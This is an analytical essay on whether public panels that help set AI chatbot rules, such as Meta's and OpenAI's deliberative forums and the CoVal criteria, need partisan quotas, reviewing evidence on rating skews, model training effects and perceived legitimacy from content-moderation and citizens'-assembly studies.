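Meta's 2023 forum was a Deliberative Poll on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 968 of them, and 393 completed the weekend event. Participants considered 38 proposals, including some on two subjects that could easily divide the parties: whether chatbots may discuss topics that people find offensive, and which perspectives chatbots should draw on.

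Chang and colleagues compare opinions by gender, age, education and chatbot use. For instance, people who had never used a chatbot were much less willing to let one be offensive, and the gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after discussion. The comparisons don't include party, although YouGov uses it for its own polls and could probably have supplied the information. Reporting the results by party would not have excluded any volunteers, and it would have shown whether the next forum needed a quota.

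One earlier project did report its results this way. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, had members of the American public help write policies for AI assistants. The team used software to look for points on which different groups agreed and GPT-4 to turn them into draft clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. For each policy, support was at least 70 to 75% in every group the team examined, including supporters of each party. Any mix of those groups would have approved the policies, so a party quota could not have changed the outcome of the vote, though it might have changed the drafts.

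The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI was much smaller. Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, organised it with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023, according to Brookings. Forty people met online over eight days to hear from experts and discuss the risks of AI and who should be held responsible for them. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes them as randomly selected adults from 21 states, ranging from college students to retirees. If 45% of adults support a party, a random draw of 40 people would include 18 of its supporters on average, but would typically be off by about three. A party quota would therefore be more useful here than in a survey of a thousand people.

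Size was also a problem for one of Stanford's two deliberations in late 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October event on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Only 52 participants came from Colorado. Even a random sample of that size would typically miss a party's share by about seven percentage points.

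In November the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, which can plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to get approval before acting. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. These preferences don't sound especially partisan. Six companies took part, including Cohere, whose chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which the company already focused on. If a company would have done what a panel recommends anyway, the panel's political make-up matters little to users.

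According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), participants in Meta's next forum came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and each country held its own deliberation. Organisers could therefore have balanced the Indian sample by Indian parties. Saudi Arabia bans political parties, so there they would have needed another measure, such as views on religion or on the pace of social change.

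### What OpenAI did with the public's proposals

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives more detail on the steps between a panel's answers and a company's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's behavior specification, the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

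A political skew is most likely to show on subjects like these. But only about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which limits what an American party quota could do. If Democrats had 15 percentage points too many of the American places and Republicans 15 too few, the surplus would be five points of the whole pool. Even with a 40-point gap in support between the parties, overall support would move by about two points. Political imbalances within the other 18 countries could add to this or cancel it out.

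OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In one, a researcher read participants' preferences and suggested changes. In the other, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the public's. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, products already in development and risks that participants had not considered. The team did not ask participants to check the final wording, so a conservative who wanted more freedom to criticise a politician, for example, had no chance to say whether the proposed rule allowed it.

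LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* summarises the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. OwnYourAI adds that the new wording excludes content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted models to write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because this could enable large-scale political targeting of individuals. It deferred a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

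A party quota would probably not have changed the decision on tailored messages. If it had increased support, OpenAI would still have had the same safety objection, and if it had reduced support, the company would have had less reason to agree. The rule on broad audiences was a clarification, which OpenAI defines as a change that fits its existing principles, so staff might have made it without public input. A panel has the most influence on proposals the company is undecided about, and a political skew would do the most harm there. Outsiders can't identify those proposals unless the company publishes its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

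### How a summary can favor the majority

The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for good answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these in two versions in *CoVal*. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria, many of them conflicting, for 986 prompts. To make the core version, a language model and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four mutually compatible ones per prompt with the highest average ratings. The team warns that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

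In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is that the answer should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another is that it should avoid expressing personal opinions. The team meant core criteria to be compatible, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably see a conflict between these two.

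A different mix of participants could have produced a different list. Suppose liberals give a criterion an average rating of 8 on a scale from −10 to 10, and conservatives give it −2. Its overall average is 5.5 with 12 liberals and four conservatives, but 3 with eight of each. If a rival criterion scores 4 and only one place is left, the first group keeps the criterion and the second drops it. Someone who reads only the core version can't tell how close the decision was.

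Even if the pool were politically balanced, the raters of many prompts would not be. An average of about 17 people rated each prompt, perhaps six of them American. If half of the American participants leaned toward each party and the team assigned prompts at random, about one prompt in five, or around 200, would have at most one American from one of the parties. The team could fix this without turning anyone away by giving each prompt to three Americans from each side, much as organisers of a deliberation can balance the group at each table.

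Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, whichever version supplied the scores. The two versions also ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. Condensing the criteria seems to lose little information about what most participants prefer. But ignoring the one participant in ten who objects to a criterion would hardly change the average result. The test also drew 685 of its 982 participants from the original pool, so it would tend to repeat any skew in that pool.

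The team has so far used the criteria to compare versions of GPT-5, and describes CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. Staff who see a low score can still decide that the criterion is wrong. If a developer trained a model to satisfy the core criteria, the majority's preferences would affect its answers more directly. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for different groups where opinion is split. Doing this for political groups would require recording participants' politics.

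### When liberals and conservatives supply the ratings

Ratings can reach a model without anyone first turning them into rules. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to questions related to gender. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and aimed for political balance. Only about 19% of participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, so a target without an enforced quota was evidently not enough.

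Conservatives gave significantly higher ratings than liberals for sensitivity and emotional awareness. The difference was about 27% in the team's statistical model, probably in the odds of a higher rating rather than in points on the scale. The two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. Race made a bigger difference than ideology on sensitivity and emotional awareness, and gender was the only trait that mattered for toxicity. A panel that rates answers for toxicity would therefore gain more from balancing men and women than from balancing liberals and conservatives.

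Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models, some on liberals' ratings and others on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness. Conservatives had been more willing to call an answer emotionally aware, so their ratings may have trained the models to a lower standard. Toxicity did not differ significantly. Another AI model scored the answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but conservatives might have scored the same answers differently.

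The five-point difference is between models that learned only from liberals and models that learned only from conservatives. If the effect is proportional to the mix, a pool with 15 points too many liberals and 15 too few conservatives would shift the result by less than one point. How a developer combines the ratings may matter more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.24 on the team's scale, compared with 0.16 when the team kept only the majority's rating of each answer. In a pool where conservatives are outnumbered, majority voting would also discard their ratings more often than other methods would.

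Questions about politics can produce larger effects. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users. For one copy, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% Republicans, and for the other the proportions were reversed. The training used 500 survey questions on which the parties differ widely. On 160 other such questions, the two copies of a Qwen model chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In every run, the copy trained on feedback mostly from simulated Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

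The effect sometimes spread to new subjects. When the team left a whole subject, such as economic policy, out of training, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34 to 40% of the questions about it, depending on the wording of the instructions. The other two models were less consistent. If a company's chatbot behaves like Qwen, asking a skewed panel only about immigration could also change the chatbot's answers about taxes.

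Törnberg and colleagues designed the experiment to make any effect visible, not to imitate a company's training. With gentler training, Qwen's copies differed on only 3% of the questions and Mistral's on 4%. The simulated users were also unrealistically uniform. Each simulated Republican preferred whichever available answer was most popular among real Republicans, so if real Republicans split 55 to 45 between two answers, all the simulated ones preferred the first. With a panel of real people, the preferences of the 45% would also reach the model.

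A follow-up test with a smaller Qwen model gives some idea of what a more ordinary skew might do. The team gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population. The middle column of the table assumes that this population is evenly divided between the parties.

| Feedback from the general population | Approximate share of Democrats behind each copy | Questions answered differently |
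|---|---|---|
| None | 90% and 10% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80% and 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70% and 30% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60% and 40% | 10.0% |
| All | 50% and 50% | 3.8% |

Both copies in the last row drew on the same population, so their disagreement is a rough measure of chance differences in training. Models trained on pools with 60% and 40% Democrats disagreed on 10% of these very partisan questions. Either model would presumably disagree less with one from a balanced pool than with the other. The team ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could easily change, but disagreement fell at every step toward balance.

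A balanced set of ratings doesn't guarantee a politically neutral model, because the model may already lean one way before training on them. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports how often a model picked the left-leaning of two options after extra training on economic material. The figure was 70% before the extra training, 42% after right-leaning material, 86% after left-leaning material and 59% after balanced material. The order of the options also mattered. After right-leaning training, the model picked the left-leaning option 62% of the time when it came first and 23% when it came second. A developer who sees a left-leaning result after consulting a balanced panel therefore shouldn't assume that the panel was skewed.

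Recording party can create a problem if the labels end up in the training data. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mix of feedback in which every example stated whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24% of test questions, though Qwen did so on only 3 to 4%. A developer who wants the same rules for everyone can use party to recruit raters and check the results, but should remove the labels before training.

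Companies may also learn from people they never recruited. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. If each company trains on feedback from its own users, that feedback may favor one party's views, and a balanced panel of 100 could contribute only a tiny part of the data. In their simulation of 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew as each model attracted a more partisan audience and learned from it, but pooling the feedback largely prevented this.

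A company can pool feedback across its own products, but this can't balance its data if the users it lacks have all gone to a competitor. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could share reference datasets and evaluation standards. A value panel could supply such a dataset by rating a fixed set of political answers. Each company could then use the ratings to check whether its users' feedback was moving its model to one side. A party quota for the panel would be worth having, because if the ratings were skewed, every company that corrected its model against them would make the same error.

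## How far perceived legitimacy depends on partisan balance

Most people who use a chatbot will have had no part in any panel that shaped its rules, but a developer may hope they will accept the rules more readily if the panel was politically balanced. The developer is then hoping for perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a body or procedure has the right to decide. A party quota could increase this belief even if it changed none of the panel's answers.

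Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a panel has the right to decide, which is different from whether it actually has that right. The public might accept a panel that a company had filled with its allies, or reject a fair one because a television host mocked it. Perceived legitimacy also differs from trust in a product. Someone may rely on a chatbot for spreadsheets and still think its maker has no right to decide how it describes gun control. Users' ratings of slant don't measure perceived legitimacy either, because users are rating the answers rather than who should set them.

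People might accept a panel's rules because its members resemble them or know the subject, because the procedure seems fair, or because they trust the organiser or like the rules. A party quota mainly affects resemblance and perceived fairness. No published experiment seems to have varied the party mix of a panel that sets rules for AI, so the evidence has to come from social media moderation, legislative committees and citizens' assemblies.

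### Politically balanced juries

In the closest experiment, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 about who should decide whether a social media post is harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 hypothetical decision-makers on five questions, such as whether a jury could be trusted and whether it should have the authority to decide. They had to imagine disagreeing with a decision, since legitimacy matters most when people dislike the result.

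The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the basic version, a jury of ordinary people had three members, who didn't have to pass a test and didn't discuss the posts. The experts also worked without discussion.

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts on the post's subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of laypeople | 3.61 |
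| Jury from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Politically balanced juries scored about half a point higher on perceived legitimacy than juries of users, but less than 0.2 points higher than nationally representative juries. That small advantage disappeared when juries had 30 members who had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the posts. Under those conditions, the representative jury scored 4.21 and the balanced one 4.15, and both matched the experts.

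Jury size may explain why. If 45% of the public supports each party, three people drawn at random have about an 18% chance of all supporting the same one, and with 30 people the chance is close to zero. Participants may have sensed that a tiny jury needs an explicit guarantee of balance and a larger one doesn't. Discussion also raised the perceived legitimacy of most kinds of jury, but it added almost nothing for the basic balanced jury, perhaps because people expected three partisans to argue angrily.

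A typical value panel has dozens of members who talk for days, so it is more like the improved juries than the basic ones. These results suggest that calling such a panel politically balanced would add little legitimacy beyond calling it representative of the country. But many people probably assume that a representative panel includes both parties. Martel and colleagues never showed anyone a jury with twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so we can't tell from their results how much legitimacy a panel would lose if the public learned that it was lopsided.

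Democrats and Republicans rated juries of ordinary people about equally. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but even they preferred experts to a basic lay jury. With all the improvements in place, Republicans rated lay juries above the best expert panels, Democrats still preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about the same. A developer that wants both parties' acceptance therefore has some reason to use ordinary people, with or without a party quota. A knowledge test might help, but there was no evidence that it raised Republicans' ratings of politically balanced juries in particular. On a value panel, a test might also exclude many people without a college education.

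### People like oneself

Research on gender gives clearer evidence that people notice who is missing. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018), in *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, asked a representative sample of Americans to read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee. The committee was either all male or gender-balanced, and it either raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment. Whichever it decided, both men and women thought the process was fairer when women took part. They also trusted the institution more and were more willing to go along with the decision.

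People objected to the all-male committee's decision itself only when it lowered the penalties. In another version, the committee set penalties for mistreating farm animals. People thought no differently of that decision when women were on the committee, but they still considered the procedure fairer.

The results held for both Republicans and Democrats, but they don't show that party balance would have the same effect as including women. According to Newswise, the article described the committee as bipartisan, so readers never judged a one-party committee. In the study, bipartisanship didn't make up for leaving out women. If a recruiter could meet a party quota only by accepting a panel of 70 men and 30 women, the panel might lose more legitimacy than it gained.

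People may also like a mixed panel but resent the quota that produced it. In *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo used a comparison that can separate the two reactions, asking people in 12 countries about local councils elected with gender quotas, councils elected without them, and all-male councils. Researchers could study partisan quotas in the same way by telling some people that a lottery happened to produce equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and others that the organisers reserved seats for each party.

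*The Legitimacy of Representation* (2017), a Norwegian survey experiment, found that people were more willing to accept a decision made by people like them who had been chosen for their expertise. They also reacted less negatively to unfavorable decisions when the group resembled them. But "people like me" could mean people of the same gender, age, class or town. A Republican nurse might feel better represented by a Democratic nurse than by a Republican banker, at least on a rule about medical advice.

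Party-like identities matter more when the subject divides people along those identities. In 2019, 49 people in Northern Ireland met to discuss whether it should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland, and researchers then surveyed 1,018 others. For each extra point of perceived similarity to the members, on a scale from 0 to 10, people were about 0.6 points more willing to accept the outcome. The survey can't show whether perceived similarity led to acceptance or the reverse, since people who like citizens' assemblies may be more likely to see themselves in the members.

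Survey respondents also rated, out of 10, how important it was to include each camp. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, gave their own side 8.7 and nationalists 7.8. Nationalists, who want to join the Republic, gave their own side 8.4 and unionists 7.9. Both camps wanted their opponents included almost as much as their own side. If Americans feel the same way about parties, a panel with both could please Democrats and Republicans, because neither side would see the other's seats as a loss.

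### A panel that leans the other way

Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested what happens when people learn that a panel is skewed. He told 1,308 Irish adults about an invented decision on a universal basic income, a weekly payment of €200 to every adult. Parliament always decided against the respondent's wishes. In one version it acted alone, and in the others it first consulted a randomly selected panel, which also opposed the respondent's view.

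A panel that closely matched the population raised both perceived fairness and willingness to accept the decision by about 60% of a standard deviation, a large effect for a few sentences of text. Other versions of the text described a panel with a surplus of five or 20 percentage points of either university graduates or people who initially disagreed with the respondent. A five-point surplus of graduates cut the gain in perceived fairness roughly in half, from 0.17 to 0.09 on Germann's scale. A five-point surplus of opponents also reduced the gains substantially, and the 20-point surpluses could eliminate them.

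A plain lottery for 100 seats will often produce a five-point surplus of one party's supporters by chance, so an organiser who publishes the panel's political make-up might lose much of the benefit to perceived legitimacy. A party quota easily prevents this. But a surplus of graduates also lowered perceived legitimacy, so a party quota that made the panel's education balance worse could lose as much legitimacy as it gained.

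Germann's respondents learned about members' opinions on the policy, and party is often a poor guide to those opinions. On government involvement in AI, for example, even a panel with a share of Democrats 15 points too high and a share of Republicans 15 points too low would overstate support by less than two points. If people care about the balance of opinion, they should hardly mind such a panel on this question.

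People may care which party a panel's members belong to even if they share the members' views on AI. Before the weekend in Dallas, Democrats and Republicans rated each other at about 20 out of 100. A Republican who feels that way may distrust such a panel if it has twice as many Democrats as Republicans. An experiment could separate reactions to party from reactions to opinions by showing people two lopsided panels with identical opinions and giving the members' party for only one.

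Germann also told respondents only about surpluses on the side they opposed, which he chose as the hardest test. In a real dispute, some people on the losing side would find that the panel had leaned their way and still decided against them. They might accept the result more readily than if the panel had been balanced, so the average loss of legitimacy across the public is probably smaller than the one he measured.

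### Disliking the verdict

Sceptics can reply that losers judge a panel by its verdict and will reject a balanced panel just as quickly as an unbalanced one. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the verdict matters. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that people tended to disagree about. Each user saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. The researchers had assigned the outcomes at random.

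Users then rated the legitimacy of each decision-maker on a scale spanning 20 points. Experts scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, while other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement with the decision mattered more. Each step up a five-point agreement scale raised the rating by about 1.9 points, and people who fully agreed gave ratings about 7.4 points higher than people who fully disagreed.

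The jury's score surprised Pan and colleagues, who had expected it to score higher than the experts because it is democratic. When users explained their answers, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the vetting would not be strict enough. Nobody had told the users how the jury would be balanced. A party quota partly addresses the first worry, since jurors with opposite views can check one another, but it doesn't help with the concern that ordinary people can't do the job well.

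People judge a panel by its composition as well as its verdict, so there is some reason to spend money on composition. Martel and colleagues found that some decision-makers seemed more legitimate than others even though everyone had to imagine disagreeing with them, and Germann found large differences among people who had lost. Both studies used hypothetical cases, however, and someone angry about an actual answer on abortion may care much less about how the panel was chosen than someone filling in a questionnaire.

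Established institutions have an advantage because they have built up goodwill, which political scientists call diffuse support, and it lets people put up with decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court, which decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore* without measurable damage to its standing. A new panel has had no time to build such support. If its first published rule concerns transgender athletes, many people will form their opinion of the panel from that rule alone.

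Organisers may be able to help people on the losing side of a decision by letting them hear from the people behind it. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) with 181 people and three subjects: the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic over foreign workers. They randomly chose some participants to talk to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions for about 45 minutes. They made a separate random choice of who would explore a chart of the interviewees, so some people did both and others neither. The chart arranged interviewees by how strongly they seemed to support each proposal. Its users had to open the profiles of three people with different positions, and each profile included short clips in the person's own voice.

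Everyone in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated wishes. Those who used the chart still found the decisions more legitimate than the other participants did, and they reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. They did not consistently become more curious about other people or more willing to engage with them, because seeing opposing opinions sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

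Fulay and colleagues didn't vary the party mix, but a value panel could use the same idea. If a panel decided that a chatbot may write satire about politicians, the developer could publish short recordings of members explaining their votes, including a Republican and a Democrat who changed their minds. A lopsided panel would have fewer such people to choose from, and one with only three Republicans might have none willing to be recorded.

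### Correct answers and accepted ones

Politically balanced groups of ordinary people can also judge facts, and platforms benefit when those judgments are accurate as well as accepted. Martel and colleagues cite research suggesting that crowds of laypeople can help identify misinformation, and do better when their members know more about politics. Other work they cite found that warning labels change people's reactions more when they come from fact-checkers than when they come from a crowd. In some cases, crowd ratings also had less effect on people on the political right.

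A crowd could therefore be accurate and still persuade few people. Suppose a balanced crowd labels 90 of 100 posts correctly and professionals label 88 correctly. A reader who trusts professionals more will still believe fewer of the crowd's labels. A popular jury can also persuade people of something false, such as a comforting rumor.

Most questions that a value panel decides have no established correct answer. Researchers can check a crowd's verdict on a vaccine rumor against medical evidence, but they can't check in the same way whether a chatbot should say "gun control" or "gun safety". Success at fact-checking might show that people from both parties can assess the same material sensibly, but not that their rule about wording is correct. To justify such a rule, the developer has to rely on fairness, good reasons and acceptance.

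X's Community Notes is the best-known attempt to earn cross-party acceptance for ordinary users' judgments. A note appears only if raters with differing viewpoints agree on it, a rule that serves some of the same purposes as a party quota. Other platforms have followed, including Meta, which announced in early 2025 that it would end its American partnership with professional fact-checkers and adopt a similar system. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too much censorship".

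Martel and colleagues question whether Meta's decision reflected what even its right-leaning users want. Among the basic versions, Republicans rated subject experts and professional fact-checkers above every kind of lay jury. Since Democrats and Republicans rated lay juries equally, a system run by users may narrow the gap between the parties without giving either its favorite arrangement.

The survey is only indirect evidence about Community Notes, because none of its juries had to reach agreement across viewpoints. Readers might trust a note more if they learn that both critics and supporters of a politician approved it than if it came from a jury of users. But requiring such agreement may do little for trust if readers don't know about the requirement. To test this, researchers could show Democrats and Republicans the same notes and attribute each one to professional fact-checkers, a majority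 of users, or users who normally disagree. They would need to include notes that embarrass each party, since people may trust any procedure that embarrasses their opponents.

### Who learns about the panel

A quota can't reassure people who have never heard of the panel. Luxembourg's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate change had far more publicity than any AI company's panel is likely to get. The prime minister promoted it, and the news media covered it. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, report that about 70% of the residents they surveyed had heard of it midway through, but respondents answered, on average, only one of three factual questions about it correctly.

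Paulis and colleagues then told residents facts about the members. One group learned that 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. Another learned that 77% of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the population put the economy first. Others read about members' education, nationality or interest in politics, and a control group read nothing further. Across the whole sample, none of these facts significantly changed residents' willingness to accept such an assembly's recommendations.

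The facts did affect some people. Those who had viewed the assembly favorably became less willing to accept its recommendations after learning that it overrepresented government supporters or environmentalists. Those who had been doubtful or neutral became more willing, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, after learning that it had the right share of Luxembourg citizens. Paulis and colleagues made a dozen comparisons of this kind, and the significant results were not strongly significant, so one or two may have arisen by chance.

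These results look much weaker than Germann's, even though the assembly's political skew was as large as the larger surpluses in his study. The most likely explanation is that the Luxembourg assembly had not yet made its recommendations, so residents answered in general terms, while every Irish respondent had just learned that the decision went against them. People may pay little attention to a skew until a panel makes a decision they dislike, and then use it as their main argument against that decision.

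A partisan imbalance would affect a panel's perceived legitimacy only if somebody pointed it out. In Luxembourg, several press articles complained that the assembly was unrepresentative. Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class, upper-class and highly educated members, but Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed this. A political skew on an AI panel in the United States would probably get more attention, because politicians already accuse chatbots of bias and could use the skew to support that accusation. A quota may therefore be more useful for protecting the panel from such criticism than for promoting it.

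Advertising a panel's partisan balance might even reduce trust. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, studied panels of citizens that write a page of advice on a ballot measure for other voters. In 2018 they gave 554 Californians a panel's statement on rent control and varied how they described the panel. Some people were told that the members were randomly selected, met for four days, heard from independent experts, or heard from advocates and opponents. None of this information made people trust such panels more, and mentioning the advocates and opponents seems to have reduced trust.

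The advocates were witnesses, not panel members, so the result doesn't show that people dislike party-balanced panels. But it suggests that a company takes a risk if it opens its press release with "45 Democrats and 45 Republicans", because readers tired of party conflict may expect more of it. The company could describe the panel as a cross-section of the country and publish the party figures where journalists and critics can find them.

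Már and Gastil's results also seem to conflict with those of Martel and colleagues, who found that several features of a jury raised its perceived legitimacy. How the studies presented the information probably matters. Martel's participants saw 20 juries in grids and compared them in pairs, which made the differences easy to notice. Már and Gastil's respondents each read a single description, attached to advice about rent control, which is closer to how the public would learn about a real panel.

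Már and Gastil also asked people in three states about panels of randomly selected citizens in general. 25% trusted them to make decisions for the public, 39% did not, and the rest were unsure. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did, and this gap was larger than the gaps by age, race or income. The panels' statements could still sway voters and improve their knowledge, and these effects hardly depended on whether people trusted such panels. So even if people follow a panel's advice, a developer can't conclude that they see the panel as legitimate.

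Some organisers already select panel members by the opinions most relevant to the subject. Sipma and Jacobs, in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, describe the Dutch climate assembly, whose members matched the population in gender, education, region, age and opinions on climate change. They designed a survey experiment that tells some people about the demographic match and others about the match in opinion. A study of AI panels could use the same design and add party as a third kind of match. It could show whether the public cares about party itself or only about having people on the panel who share its concerns.

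### Distrust of the company

Many people may object more to the company behind a panel than to the panel's members. When an Anthropic survey asked Americans which institutions they trusted with decisions about AI, AI companies came last, at 15%. The federal government got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Similarly, participants in a study by Martel and colleagues rated the head of a social media company about as legitimate as a coin flip.

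A panel could help by taking a decision away from the company. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 25% of users thought that paid contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, while only 2% said anything similar about expert panels or juries. But those users read only a short description. On a real value panel, the company may choose the recruiter, write the questions, pay for the briefings and decide what to do with the results, and reporters would probably mention all of that.

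Balancing a panel by party addresses only some of the reasons people distrust it. Reserving seats for Republicans may reassure conservatives who think technology companies lean left. It will not reassure people who think the company cares only about profit, because a panel with members from both parties can serve the company's interests as easily as a panel from one. By 2026, Democrats had less confidence in AI companies than Republicans did, so the people hardest to reassure may be those who gain nothing from a Republican quota.

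Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, found that the gains in legitimacy from involving citizens came from people with little political trust. If this carries over from governments to companies, a company that hardly anyone trusts has a lot to gain from a panel. But it may not, because citizens can vote out a government that ignores a panel, whereas users can only switch to another chatbot, whose maker they may trust no more.

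The gains in legitimacy also depend on whether decision-makers follow the panel's recommendations. In his article on skewed panels, Germann cites two experiments on governments that disregarded them. In one, the gain could disappear, and in the other, the process could look worse than if nobody had consulted a panel. AI companies take this risk whenever they make the final decision themselves. Many of the people OpenAI consulted wanted it to allow tailored political messages, and it took this risk when it refused.

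A company can explain such a refusal. The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But people who did not get the policy they wanted found it hard to believe that politicians had really listened. They may be even harder to convince when a company is defending its own product.

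A company might do more for its panel's legitimacy by giving up some control than by adjusting the party mix. It could let an outside body recruit the members and approve the briefings. It could also commit in advance to adopt certain kinds of recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The outside body would also be well placed to set and check any party quota, since few people would take the company's word that its panel was balanced.
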